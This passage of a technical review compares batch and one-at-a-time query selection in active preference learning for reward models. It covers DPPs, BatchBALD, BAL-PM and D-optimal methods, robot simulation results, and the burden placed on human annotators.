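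They use this construction to prove that a policy with batches of size k may obtain only a fraction of order log²(k)/k of the best sequential value. The bound is weak for small batches. In their proof, a batch of k earns at most about log₂²(k) + 1 points. For k = 10 this limit is 12, which is more than the batch size and so no restriction. It is 45 for k = 100 and 100 for k = 1,000. The loss comes from having to fill every batch to the same size, and they show that a learner free to decide when to update can avoid most of it.

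### A guarantee that counts one query per batch

In Theorem 3.1 of their 2018 paper, Bıyık and Sadigh give a guarantee specific to reward learning. It applies to volume removal, which scores a query by how much probability the answer removes from the candidate weights before the learner rescales the posterior. When answers are noisy, this is the equivalent of counting the values an answer eliminates.

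A greedy learner updates after each answer and then asks the query expected to remove the most volume. Suppose the best adaptive plan removes a volume V with m queries. Adaptive submodularity implies that each greedy query closes, on average, at least 1/m of the gap between the volume removed so far and V. If m is 10, each query leaves at most 90% of the gap, so less than 10% is left after 22 queries (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). In general, a greedy learner removes at least (1 − ε)V after about m·ln(1/ε) queries.

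Suppose the learner now asks ten queries per round, and each batch includes the single best query. That query still closes at least a tenth of the distance. The other nine can't restore any removed volume, and the proof assumes that they remove none. The same guarantee therefore holds after 22 rounds, which now require 220 answers. In general, a learner that asks k queries per batch needs at most k times as many questions to match the guarantee.

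A batch of ten copies of the best query would satisfy the theorem just as well, so the theorem gives no way to tell a well-composed batch from a useless one. It guarantees no more waits for an update than greedy sequential selection would need for the same guarantee, but it doesn't guarantee a shorter session. If an update takes s seconds and an answer takes a seconds, the guaranteed limit is 22(s + a) seconds for queries asked one at a time and 22(s + 10a) seconds for batches of ten, which is always longer. Any saving for a single person has to come from the other nine queries in each batch, which the proof doesn't account for. Several people answering at once could bring the two times closer, but together they would still give ten times as many answers.

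The guarantee also concerns volume, which can shrink without every estimate becoming more accurate. A strip one unit long and 0.01 units wide has 1% of the area of a unit square. If the remaining candidates fill such a strip, the learner has removed 99% of the volume but may know no more than before about the combination of weights that varies along the strip's length.

### How typical are the worst cases?

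Updating between answers probably helps less when some answers are wrong. With two threshold queries, waiting for the first answer before choosing the second query gained 0.50 bits when answers were perfect, but only 0.02 bits when 30% were wrong. That calculation is exact for two queries and one unknown weight. A similar drop over a whole session is plausible but not shown, and the result doesn't apply to the number of queries needed to identify a threshold exactly.

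Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong and that the errors are independent even when the learner repeats a question. With 1,024 possible values, a sequential learner can ask each of its ten questions seven times and accept the majority answer. These 70 answers identify the right value about 97% of the time. A fixed plan is chosen before it's clear which thresholds will matter, so it has to repeat nearly all of them and needs at least about 3,000 answers to match that reliability. Noise increases the number of answers needed under both approaches, but the sequential learner still needs far fewer. Golovin and Krause also distinguish persistent noise, where a repeated question always gets the same answer, so repeating questions would help neither approach.

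Having many features protects a batch more reliably, at least when the batch is small, because it raises the geometric ceiling on the batch's information. For forty error-free answers, the ceilings in bits are:

| Number of features | Forty in turn | Four batches of ten | One batch of forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 32.1 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 40 | 39.5 | 22.9 |

With seven features, geometry alone barely reduces the maximum information that batches of ten can provide, but it reduces the maximum for a single batch of forty by nearly half. These limits are proved, but it is only plausible that a real query pool contains batches that come close to them.

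Batching may lose less in early rounds than the worst cases suggest, because many different queries are informative before the learner knows much. This is proved for the first d error-free queries, which can test the signs of d weights without loss. For later queries it is a conjecture, and the logistic model is a reason to doubt it, because updating seems to matter most early on in that model. A first batch can therefore contain little redundancy and still miss the questions that the learner would have chosen after an early update.

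## How can a batch avoid asking the same thing twice?

The best batch is the set of k queries whose answers together reveal the most about the weights. If the answers are y1, …, yk, the learner wants the set with the highest joint information gain:

I(y1, …, yk; w) = H(w) − E[H(w | y1, …, yk)]

Finding that set exactly takes far too long. Biyik and colleagues first cut their pool of 500,000 queries to the 200 with the highest individual information gain. That still leaves about 2.25 × 10^16 possible batches of ten, and a computer that scored a million batches a second would need about 700 years to try them all.

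Most practical methods look for queries that score well individually and lie far apart, rather than calculating the joint gain. They use the distance between the queries' feature differences ψ as a proxy for redundancy. If the shortlist of the 200 best queries contains only similar ones, no later step can restore the variety in the rest of the pool.

### From the top ten to successive elimination

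The simplest method takes the k queries with the highest scores. Biyik and colleagues call this greedy selection, but unlike the greedy choice described earlier, it doesn't update the scores as the batch fills. It can therefore select nearly identical queries, as it did in the eight-value example.

Medoid selection groups the shortlist into k clusters of queries with similar ψ and takes the medoid of each, which is the query with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. It doesn't use the cluster's average because there may be no pair of trajectories with that average ψ. Taking one query per cluster prevents near-copies, but the scores don't affect which shortlisted queries are chosen.

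Medoids are in the middle of their clusters, so they can still be fairly close together. Boundary medoid selection first discards every query that isn't on the convex hull of the shortlist, which in two dimensions is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. It then clusters the remaining queries and takes the medoids. Bıyık and Sadigh illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which the learner has to choose five of 16 queries. Using only queries on the hull keeps the selected ones apart, but it also excludes any query in the interior, however informative.

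In successive elimination, the learner finds the two closest queries on the shortlist, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until k are left. The query with the highest score always survives because it never has the lower score in a pair.

The method's weakness is that it compares each query's score only with that of its nearest neighbour. A query with a poor score can reach the final batch because no other query is near it, while a much better one is dropped because a neighbour scores slightly higher.

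### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that gives more probability to varied ones. Biyik and colleagues use it to weigh scores against similarity for the whole batch. They build a matrix L with one row and one column for each query on the shortlist:

L_ij = q_i · S_ij · q_j

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / (2σ²))

Here q_i is the information gain of query i on its own, and S_ij is the similarity of queries i and j. The similarity is 1 if they have the same ψ and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The probability of a batch A is proportional to the determinant of L_A, the part of L that contains only the rows and columns of the queries in A. For two queries, this is

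det(L_A) = q_1² · q_2² · (1 − S_12²)

High scores raise the determinant and similarity lowers it. Two identical queries have a determinant of zero, whatever their scores.

Suppose the learner has to choose two of three queries with scores of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7. Queries 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

| Batch | Sum of scores | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
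| {1, 2} | 1.95 | 1.00 × 0.9025 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.088 |
| {1, 3} | 1.70 | 1.00 × 0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.485 |
| {2, 3} | 1.65 | 0.9025 × 0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.438 |

Choosing the two queries with the highest scores would select {1, 2}, but the DPP gives {1, 3} a higher probability. Successive elimination also selects {1, 3}, because queries 1 and 2 are the closest pair and it removes query 2, which has the lower score.

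If query 3 had a score of 0.2, the two methods would favor different batches. The determinant of {1, 3} would be only 0.040, so the DPP would favor {1, 2}, while successive elimination would still keep query 3. Which batch is better depends on how much the answer to query 2 would add once the learner knew the answer to query 1, and neither method measures that.

The full version of the method has two more parameters, γ and α. It replaces each score q in the matrix with q^(γ/α) and raises the volume that the determinant measures to the power α. A higher γ gives more weight to the scores, and a higher α gives more weight to diversity. The simpler formula above is the case where γ = α. If γ is four times α, the determinants in the example become 0.065 for {1, 2} and 0.057 for {1, 3}, so the learner goes back to choosing the two near-copies.

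Biyik and colleagues look for the most probable batch under the DPP, which is faster to approximate than a random draw. The outer power α doesn't affect which batch is most probable, so only the ratio γ/α and the width σ need values. In the experiments, they set γ to 1 and base σ on the typical distance between neighbouring points when k points lie at random in a unit cube with one dimension per feature.

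### How good is the greedy search?

Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, so the learner builds a batch one query at a time. It starts with the highest-scoring query, then repeatedly adds the one that gives the largest determinant. Each addition multiplies the determinant by the new query's squared score and by the share of the query that the current batch doesn't cover. In the example, after query 1, this factor is 0.088 for query 2 and 0.485 for query 3.

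Çivril and Magdon-Ismail proved earlier that, for a batch of k queries, greedy search gets within a factor of k^O(k) of the highest probability. This guarantee is weak, because the factor for a batch of ten is ten billion even if the constant hidden in the exponent is only 1. Biyik and colleagues prove a better factor of e^k, about 22,000 for ten queries, for a method that first lets the batch contain fractions of queries and then rounds them to whole ones. No efficient method can do much better in general, because approximating the answer within a factor of 2^(ck) is hard for some constant c above zero.

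They tested greedy search and rounding on 200 random queries with equal scores, repeating the test 100 times for each batch size. Rounding found an equal or better batch in 93% of the runs with k = 3 and 97% with k = 20. They still used greedy search in the learning experiments because rounding needs much more computation for large batches. These guarantees all concern the determinant, and a batch with a high determinant doesn't necessarily have a high joint information gain.

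### Adding queries by joint information gain

*BatchBALD* also fills the batch one query at a time, but it scores each addition directly by the joint information gain. With a shortlist of 200, the learner calculates 200 scores for the first query, 199 for the second and so on, for a total of 1,955 in a batch of ten. The earlier 63% guarantee for greedy choice applies to this batch.

The calculation uses the joint version of the formula for a single query:

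I(y1, …, yk; w) = H(y1, …, yk) − Σ E[H(yi | w)]

The sum on the right is easy to calculate because the answers are independent once w is known, so the learner can find each query's entropy separately. The joint entropy H(y1, …, yk) is harder because it depends on the probability of every possible pattern of answers. For each sampled w, the learner stores the probability of every pattern for the queries already in the batch. To test another query, it multiplies these by the probability of each possible answer to the new query and averages over the samples.

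The number of possible answer patterns limits the size of the batch. Four images of handwritten digits have 10,000 possible sets of labels, and *BatchBALD* calculated the entropy exactly only for about the first four images in each batch, then estimated it from 10,000 random patterns for the rest. A comparison has only two answers, so ten comparisons have 1,024 patterns. With 1,000 sampled weights and a shortlist of 200, choosing the tenth query takes about 200 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in around a second.

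Greedy joint selection is therefore practical for a robot with a handful of features and batches of ten. But the number of sampled weights also limits batch size. A thousand samples can represent at most log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, of uncertainty, so the estimate becomes unreliable when a batch might reveal that much. Larger batches need more samples as well as more patterns.

### Why is distance only a proxy?

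The distance between two queries' ψ vectors often indicates how much their answers would overlap, but it can be badly wrong.

The clearest example of a repeated question is a query with its two options swapped. If a passenger never errs, asking whether they prefer B to A adds nothing after asking whether they prefer A to B. But swapping the options turns ψ into −ψ, so the two queries are very far apart under the distance formula. In a pool of randomly ordered pairs, near-reversals are as common as near-copies.

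A measure based on the posterior avoids this mistake. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the joint information gain is approximately

½ · log2 det(I + G), with G_ij = √(a_i a_j) · ψ_iᵀ C ψ_j

Here I is the identity matrix and a_i is p(1 − p) for query i, the factor from the Fisher information. The entry G_ij measures how closely the reward differences of the two queries vary together over the plausible weights. For a simple example, let C be the identity matrix, set every p to 0.5, and make the first query ψ = (2, −2):

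| Second query | ψ | Distance from the first | det(I + G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same query | (2, −2) | 0 | 5 |
| The options swapped | (−2, 2) | 5.7 | 5 |
| A different trade-off | (2, 2) | 4.0 | 9 |

The reversed query is the farthest from the first but is as redundant as a copy. If the person never errs, ψ and 2ψ are also redundant despite the distance between them, because they always get the same answer.

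The distance between queries also doesn't depend on what the learner already knows. For example, earlier answers might have narrowed the passenger's one unknown trade-off θ to between 0.50 and 0.51. If all values in that range are equally likely and the answers are error-free, thresholds at 0.5025, 0.505 and 0.5075 would provide the maximum of 2 bits. But neighbouring queries in this batch are only 0.0035 apart in ψ, so a DPP with a fixed σ treats them as near-copies and may replace one with a distant query that has a much lower score. The σ that Biyik and colleagues use depends only on the batch size and the number of features, so it doesn't shrink as the learner's uncertainty does.

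### Which method learned fastest in 2024?

Biyik and colleagues compared six ways of building batches on five simulated tasks: moving a robot arm, driving, tossing an object into a basket, landing a spacecraft and swimming. For each task, they generated 100 random reward functions and simulated a user for each one who always answered correctly, though the learner assumed that answers could be wrong. The learner asked six batches of ten queries, or nine batches on the spacecraft task, Lunar Lander, which has six features and is harder to learn. They measured alignment as the cosine of the angle between the learned and true reward weights. They then ranked the methods by the area under the alignment curve, so methods that approached the true weights early did well.

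| Rank | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | DPP with greedy search |
| 2 | Successive elimination |
| 3 | Simulated annealing on joint information gain |
| 4 | Boundary medoids |
| 5 | Medoids |
| 6 | Top k |

The DPP did significantly better than every other method on four of the five tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination did best on the fifth, Lunar Lander. Lunar Lander's larger number of features may have made the standard σ a poor fit, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On the driving task, successive elimination only matched simulated annealing, and on Lunar Lander, medoids did no better than top k.

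Simulated annealing, which came third, tries to maximise the joint information gain directly by making random changes to a batch, and it accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Biyik and colleagues stopped it after the time their slowest batch method took, since a long search would defeat the purpose of batching. A longer or better search might have found stronger batches, so the third place is weak evidence about whether joint information gain is a good goal. The comparison also left out the greedy joint selection of *BatchBALD*, which would have been harder to beat at this batch size.

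The methods that emphasise diversity may have benefited from the error-free users, because repeating a question only helps when some answers are wrong. The case against taking the top k is still strong, because the better methods add so little time. On each task, the fastest and slowest of the six methods differed by less than half a second in average time per query.

### Batches of hundreds for language models

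Developers of language models often collect hundreds of comparisons between updates, so they can't score every combination of answers. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used batches of 320 from a pool of about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. They argue that even greedy approximations to joint scoring require too much computation at this scale.

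Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts to the information gain of each pair:

score = information gain + β · [log D(x) − digamma(n(x) + 1)/d]

Here x is the prompt, in this case the post that the model must summarise. D(x) measures how isolated the prompt is from others in the language model's feature space, and n(x) is the number of nearby prompts that the learner has already selected. The digamma function behaves much like a logarithm, and β and d are settings that control the size of the bonus. With the values Melo and colleagues chose, the first nearby selection lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by about 0.003.

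Each time the learner adds a pair to the batch, it updates these counts but not the information gains. Updating a count takes far less computation than recalculating a joint gain, but without the joint gain, BAL-PM never checks whether two answers would give overlapping information. Comparisons on two unrelated posts might both test whether people like shorter summaries, while two comparisons on the same post might test length and accuracy.

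Even so, the bonus greatly reduced repetition. When the learner took the top 320 pairs by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, they were all distinct for almost all of training. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on a set of news articles that it hadn't trained on. Removing either the information gain or the prompt bonus made the results worse.

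BAL-PM also did better than three methods that use randomness to reduce repetition. These methods select pairs at random, giving a higher probability to pairs with higher information gain, so a group of near-copies is less likely to fill the batch. They are simple to add to an existing system, but each has a setting for how much randomness to use.

Such settings are a problem for most of these methods, including DPPs. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) points out that the right values depend on the dataset, while active learning collects the data only once. Melo and colleagues chose their values by final performance on a held-out set of labelled comparisons, which a team starting on a new task wouldn't have.

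*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a score with fewer settings. It treats the last layer of the reward model as a linear reward and applies the Fisher information determinant described earlier, a criterion statisticians call D-optimality. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, maximising this determinant is closely related to maximising the joint information gain. The score also treats a question with its options swapped as the same question, because ψψᵀ is the same for ψ and −ψ. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier rounds, so the learner also avoids repeating questions from previous batches.

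Searching for the best subset is again too slow, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start from the total information M of all the candidates and calculate how much the determinant would change if each one counted slightly less. The learner then takes the candidates with the largest effect, which is proportional to

p(1 − p) · ψᵀ M⁻¹ ψ

This brings back some of the redundancy that the determinant was meant to prevent. Two identical candidates have the same effect, so the learner takes both unless the cut-off falls between them. A direction that many candidates share makes M larger and reduces the effect of each, which partly limits the redundancy. But unlike a greedy search, the learner doesn't update the effects as it fills the batch.

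The shortcut still worked well in their experiments with three language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless responses. The two D-optimal methods learned more than the alternatives, including BatchBALD, from the same number of comparisons, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues suggest that BatchBALD may be less robust because it needs assumptions about the uncertainty in every layer of the network. Existing reward models, not people, supplied the answers, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work when human annotators disagree.

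In a two-dimensional test, the D-optimal method often compared many points with the same one, which put them all on a common scale. Selecting the questions with the most uncertain answers paired points with similar rewards. Selecting those with the largest predicted differences produced comparisons with extreme points, and the answers were often easy to guess.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents Fisher information as a better-founded alternative to heuristic scores and also credits work by Feng and colleagues. Other methods also use the linear last layer. Hübotter and colleagues use the same approximation to choose batches of images for fine-tuning a classifier, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a linear reward on fixed language-model features in batches of 50 comparisons. With any of these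 methods, if the network gives two different questions nearly the same features, the learner will treat them as redundant and may never ask the second.

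## What happened when robot learners tried both?

One research group has directly compared the two methods in two sets of robot simulations, the first by Bıyık and Sadigh in 2018 and the second by Biyik and colleagues in 2024. Batches of ten needed far less computing time per question in every task. Asking one question at a time gave more accurate weights per question in the simplest task but did worse in two others, where the sequential learner seems to have failed for a reason unrelated to batching.

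### Tasks and measures

Five of the six tasks in the 2018 experiments simulated a machine: a car in traffic, a lunar lander, an underpowered car on a hill, a swimmer, and a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. In the sixth, the linear dynamical system, the learner set five numbers and the simulator returned them unchanged as the trajectory's features, so the learner could show the user any combination of feature values within range. The 2024 experiments left out this task and the hill car, and added a robot arm that reaches for an object.

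Simulated users with random weights answered the queries. In the linear system, they made mistakes at the rate the logistic model predicts. In the other tasks, they always chose the option with the higher reward.

Both papers measure the alignment between the learned and true weights. A value of 0.9 means they are 26 degrees apart, and 0.99 means 8 degrees. The 2024 paper also measures the log-likelihood of a held-out set of comparisons, which rises as the learner gives more probability to the correct answers. The two measures can disagree. If two features almost always rise and fall together, a learner can assign one feature's weight to the other, which lowers its alignment, and still predict nearly every answer.

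The sequential learner generated its own queries using Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method, which adjusts the control inputs of two trajectories to raise the query's score. The batch learner chose ten queries at a time from the pool of 500,000. In 2018, the score was volume removal and the main batch method was successive elimination. In 2024, the score was information gain and the main batch method was the DPP, which was the best of the batch methods.

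### Learning per question

In the linear system, the sequential learner reached a higher alignment than any batch method after the same number of queries. Successive elimination came second and random selection last. Bıyık (2022) reports the same comparison in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* and says the sequential learner's lead over successive elimination was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

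This is the best evidence from robotics that updating after every answer reduces the number of questions needed, but it comes from ten runs. The significance tests in the 2018 paper also pooled each run's alignment at nine numbers of queries. These nine measurements aren't independent, because a run that is ahead after 20 queries is likely to be ahead after 30, so pooling them makes a difference look more certain than it is.

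The sequential learner's lead over the batch learner also doesn't measure the value of updating alone. With five features, the answers to ten fixed queries can carry up to 9 bits if the user makes no errors, so geometry alone should put the batch learner only slightly behind. But its first ten queries were also random, as Bıyık and Sadigh mention when they suggest starting with smaller batches, and it could choose only from the pool, while the sequential learner could compose any query. In five dimensions, 500,000 random points are about as dense as a grid with 14 steps along each axis. That is fine enough for early questions but may be too coarse later, when the learner needs to distinguish very similar weights.

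In Lunar Lander and the tossing task, however, the sequential learner did worse than the batch learner with the same number of answers, in both 2018 and 2024. Greedy selection could in principle explain this. Bıyık points out that choosing each query greedily by information gain can do much worse than the best plan in extreme cases, even when the goal is to learn the weights themselves. But neither the two papers nor the thesis gives this as the reason.

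Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the search for queries was at fault. The score has many local peaks as the control inputs vary, so a search that only moves to higher scores can stop at a poor query. The number of control inputs doesn't seem to be the problem. A tossing query has only eight, the fewest of any machine task, while a swimming query has 48, and neither paper names swimming as a failure. Tossing may be hard to search because a small change to a throw often has little effect on where the object lands, while a slightly larger change sends it somewhere very different.

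Bıyık later added a second possible cause, the known faults of volume removal. Under the logistic model, volume removal gives its highest score to any query whose two answers are equally likely, including a comparison of two identical trajectories. A learner that generates its own queries can move towards such pairs, whereas a pool of random pairs contains few of them.

The 2024 results make this second explanation less likely. By then the group had replaced volume removal with information gain, which gives identical trajectories a score of zero, and the sequential learner still did badly in the same two tasks. Biyik and colleagues attribute the failure to the continuous search. If they are right, the batch learner did better in these tasks because it had a pool, and a sequential learner with the same pool might well have outperformed it.

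### Learning per minute

The timings favour batches everywhere. This table gives the average number of seconds that the computer needed to produce one query, with successive elimination as the batch method for 2018 and the DPP for 2024:

| Task | 2018, one at a time | 2018, batches of ten | 2024, one at a time | 2024, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 | 2.9 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 | 2.9 |
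| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Swimming | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 | 2.9 |
| Hill car | 96.4 | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Robot arm | not tested | not tested | too slow to run | 3.4 |

The robot arm has seven control inputs at each of 19 time steps, so composing a query with two trajectories means optimising 266 numbers, which the sequential learner couldn't do in a reasonable time. The researchers kept the search manageable in the other tasks by shortening them to five time steps for a drive and two for a toss.

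Biyik and colleagues also plotted accuracy against time for the first four minutes of learning, averaged over 100 runs. The batch learner was clearly ahead of both the sequential learner and random selection. The table shows why it beat the sequential learner. In four minutes, the sequential learner could produce six queries in the driving task, five in tossing, three in Lunar Lander and one in swimming, while the batch learner could produce 70 or 80 in each.

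The batch learner got so many more answers that it could ask much worse questions and still do better. Its advantage would be smaller with real people, who take time over every answer, than with the simulated users, who answered instantly. But real people would still find it hard to accept a wait of 36 seconds or more before each question.

### Two changes at once

Because only the batch learner used a pool, the experiments changed two things at once. This affects the timings as well as the accuracy.

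Putting queries in batches of ten can cut the computing time per query by at most a factor of ten, because it only shares the work of one round among ten queries. In 2024 the measured reductions were larger, at about 13-fold in driving, 16-fold in tossing, 23-fold in Lunar Lander and 51-fold in swimming, so the pool must account for the rest.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. At 2.9 seconds per query, a round of ten took 29 seconds. A sequential learner with the same pool would have to do nearly all of that work for every query, since it would draw new sample weights and score the pool again after each answer. It would therefore need up to 29 or 30 seconds per query in all four tasks:

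| Task | One at a time, composed | One at a time, from the pool (estimate) | Batches of ten, from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| Tossing | 46 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| Lunar Lander | 69 s | 30 s | 3.0 s |
| Swimming | 146 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |

On this estimate, using the pool made queries 1.3 to 5 times faster, and batching made them about a further ten times faster. The 2018 figures are similar, at 38 to 55 seconds per query for a sequential learner that uses the pool. The estimate assumes that the published batch times include drawing the sample weights.

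Both papers acknowledge the problem and respond to it. Biyik and colleagues accept that the comparison of computing times may look biased, but argue that a sequential learner would be slow even with a pool, because it would have to score the queries after every answer instead of once every ten, and rerun the Metropolis sampler each time.

The estimate supports them on this point. It also supports their conclusion about learning per minute, because a sequential learner using the pool would have had time for only eight queries in four minutes. Eight answers carry at most eight bits, while the batch learner had 70 or 80 answers.

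The reply is weaker on how much each method learns per question. Biyik and colleagues write that the sequential learner would "naturally" do better than the DPP if it chose from the same pool, but that this would be too slow. Half a minute per question is slow for a person who is waiting, but it doesn't justify leaving the test out of a simulation, since the sequential learner they did test was even slower.

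They also say that a pool could make the sequential learner less accurate. This seems at odds with the first claim, but the two could hold for different tasks. In Lunar Lander and tossing, a pool would let the learner avoid a search that fails. In the linear system, where the search works well, a pool would exclude some of the best queries. Only an experiment with the pool could show which effect is larger in each task.

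The half minute isn't fixed either. Scoring 500,000 queries against 1,000 sample weights takes 500 million probability calculations, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. A learner could also score only a few thousand random queries from the pool each time and probably find one nearly as good as the best. The sampler is harder to speed up because each step of its random walk starts from the previous one. The papers report only the total time, so it isn't clear which part takes longest.

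### Changing only the batch size

A second experiment in the 2024 paper comes closest to a like-for-like test. Biyik and colleagues ran the DPP learner on the driving task with several batch sizes, averaging over 100 runs. Every learner found its queries in the same way, from the pool, which avoids the main confound. With a batch size of k = 1, the DPP method would take the query with the highest information gain, so one-at-a-time selection from the pool is the same method with the smallest possible batch.

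They plotted alignment, held-out log-likelihood and average time per query. They interpret the curves as a trade-off in which larger batches take less time per query, but the learner needs more queries to reach the same accuracy. They don't quantify how many more. They also don't separately measure the extra time it takes to select queries one at a time from the pool, leaving it to be inferred from these curves.

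The direction of this result agrees with the geometric limits on how much a fixed batch can reveal. The learner's shortlist also grew with the batch size. It held 20 queries for each place in the batch, so a batch of five came from the best 100 queries and a batch of ten from the best 200. A longer shortlist gives the DPP more varied queries to choose from but also includes weaker ones. This difference is much smaller than the one between composing queries and choosing them from a pool.

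Bıyık and Sadigh ran a similar test in 2018 on the linear system, with successive elimination, volume removal and ten runs, and saw the same trade-off. The two tests agree despite using different tasks, scores and batch methods, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size is much less certain, and a designer can't use either paper to predict how many extra questions a batch of ten will require.

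### Ten people, 300 questions each

Both papers also describe a study with real users. Ten people aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulations before, answered 150 queries on driving and 150 on tossing. The learner chose the queries in batches of ten by successive elimination with volume removal, so it updated its estimate 15 times per task. The researchers asked for safe and efficient driving. In the tossing task, each person could aim for either basket.

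The researchers judged that the learned reward produced safe and sensible driving after 70 queries, or seven rounds, though this tested only steering because the speed was fixed. Tossing took about 100 queries to settle. They judged both tasks by looking at the resulting behaviour, because calculating alignment requires a real person's true weights, which nobody knows.

The learner detected differences between people. Eight of the ten had similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The posterior was wider for these two, so the estimates of their weights were less certain. In the tossing task, three people preferred the nearer basket. Some of those who preferred the farther one would rather see the object thrown too far than into the wrong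 basket, because a long throw was at least an attempt at the right one. A few weren't sure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the estimates for them were also less certain.

The study shows that batches of ten can work with people who make mistakes and hesitate. It doesn't compare batches with single questions, since nobody answered queries chosen one at a time. It also had no group that answered random queries, so it doesn't measure the benefit of choosing queries actively. The participants never saw batches chosen by the DPP, which did best in the later simulations.

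### Has anyone repeated the comparison since?

No robotics study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested one-at-a-time and batch selection on the same pool of queries. An earlier paper by the same group, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019), tested the DPP on four robot tasks with a pool of 100,000 queries, but compared it only with other batch methods.

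Two recent studies vary the batch size. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on a simulated walking robot when 20% of the answers were false. All four sizes performed similarly.

Their method needs batches of more than one question to allow for false answers. It keeps a set of candidate reward functions and, after each batch, discards those that disagree with too many of the answers. If γ is the largest share of false answers that the designer expects, a candidate may disagree with up to ⌈γN⌉ answers in a batch of N (γN rounded up). With γ = 0.2, that allows one disagreement in a batch of five and four in a batch of 20. In a batch of one, the rule still allows one disagreement, so no answer could rule out a candidate. A Bayesian learner can allow for false answers and still update after every question,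 because a single wrong answer never rules a candidate out completely.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tests 5, 10, 20 and 40 comparisons per batch on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or opens a window, a drawer or a door. Batches of five gave the worst results, and the other sizes differed little. The paper uses 20 comparisons per batch instead of 40 partly to avoid unnecessary labelling, which suggests that learners with smaller batches received fewer answers in total. The poor results with batches of five are therefore probably not evidence against frequent updating. The answers came from a model that interprets images and text, not from people.

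Some robots still choose their questions one at a time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot updates on all the earlier answers and then chooses the next comparison by information gain, much as the sequential learner did in 2024.

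## What does each way of asking demand of the person?

A person answering comparisons has to give a certain number of answers, think about each one, and be available when the learner needs a reply, and they may also have to wait for the next question. Batch size can affect all four of these demands. But none of the user studies in this section compared different batch sizes, so most claims about the effects of batching are inferences from how the learner chooses its queries.

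| Burden | Likely effect of larger batches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | More answers for the same accuracy | Simulations that varied the batch size |
| Difficulty of each answer | Somewhat easier on average | Inference |
| Waiting | Fewer waits, and usually less waiting in total | Computing times measured in simulations; the effect on people is inferred |
| Freedom to answer when convenient | More freedom | Inference |

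### Fewer answers, but harder ones

A learner can also need fewer answers if the person first gives a demonstration, which is richer than a comparison. Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, gave a simulated learner one demonstration before its first question. After ten queries, it was as accurate as a learner without the demonstration was after 30 queries in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a robot arm. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that demonstrations should come before questions, because the learner can then ask about what the demonstrations left unclear.

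This saving can make the task harder for the person. Many people struggled when Palan and colleagues had them steer a real robot arm from a keyboard. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares ratings from two groups of 12 people on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. People who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for people who answered comparisons. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

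In Palan and colleagues' simulations, ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. But a person ranking three trajectories must watch one more than in a pairwise comparison and make more than one judgement, so counting questions underestimates their effort.

### Why did volume removal ask impossible questions?

The choice of acquisition function strongly affects how hard the questions are for the person. Volume removal, which early robot learners used, can favour questions that nobody can answer.

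Volume removal scores a query by how much total probability the candidate weights lose, before rescaling, when the answer comes in. If the learner gave answer A a probability of P(A), that answer removes 1 − P(A). Averaged over both answers,

expected volume removed = P(A)·(1 − P(A)) + P(B)·(1 − P(B))

This is highest, at 0.5, when the learner considers both answers equally likely. The formula doesn't take into account why the answer is hard to predict. The hurried and cautious passengers, at 50% each, show what goes wrong:

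| Trajectory A, compared with B | P(A) if hurried | P(A) if cautious | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster, much closer | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Identical to B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Much faster, much farther away | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 bits |

If the passenger chooses between two identical trajectories, each candidate's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This removes half the volume, but rescaling returns both probabilities to 0.5, so the choice provides no information.

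Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under volume removal, no query can score higher than a pair of identical options. They argue that the method worked in earlier studies because the search for queries tended to stop at a local maximum before it reached such a pair.

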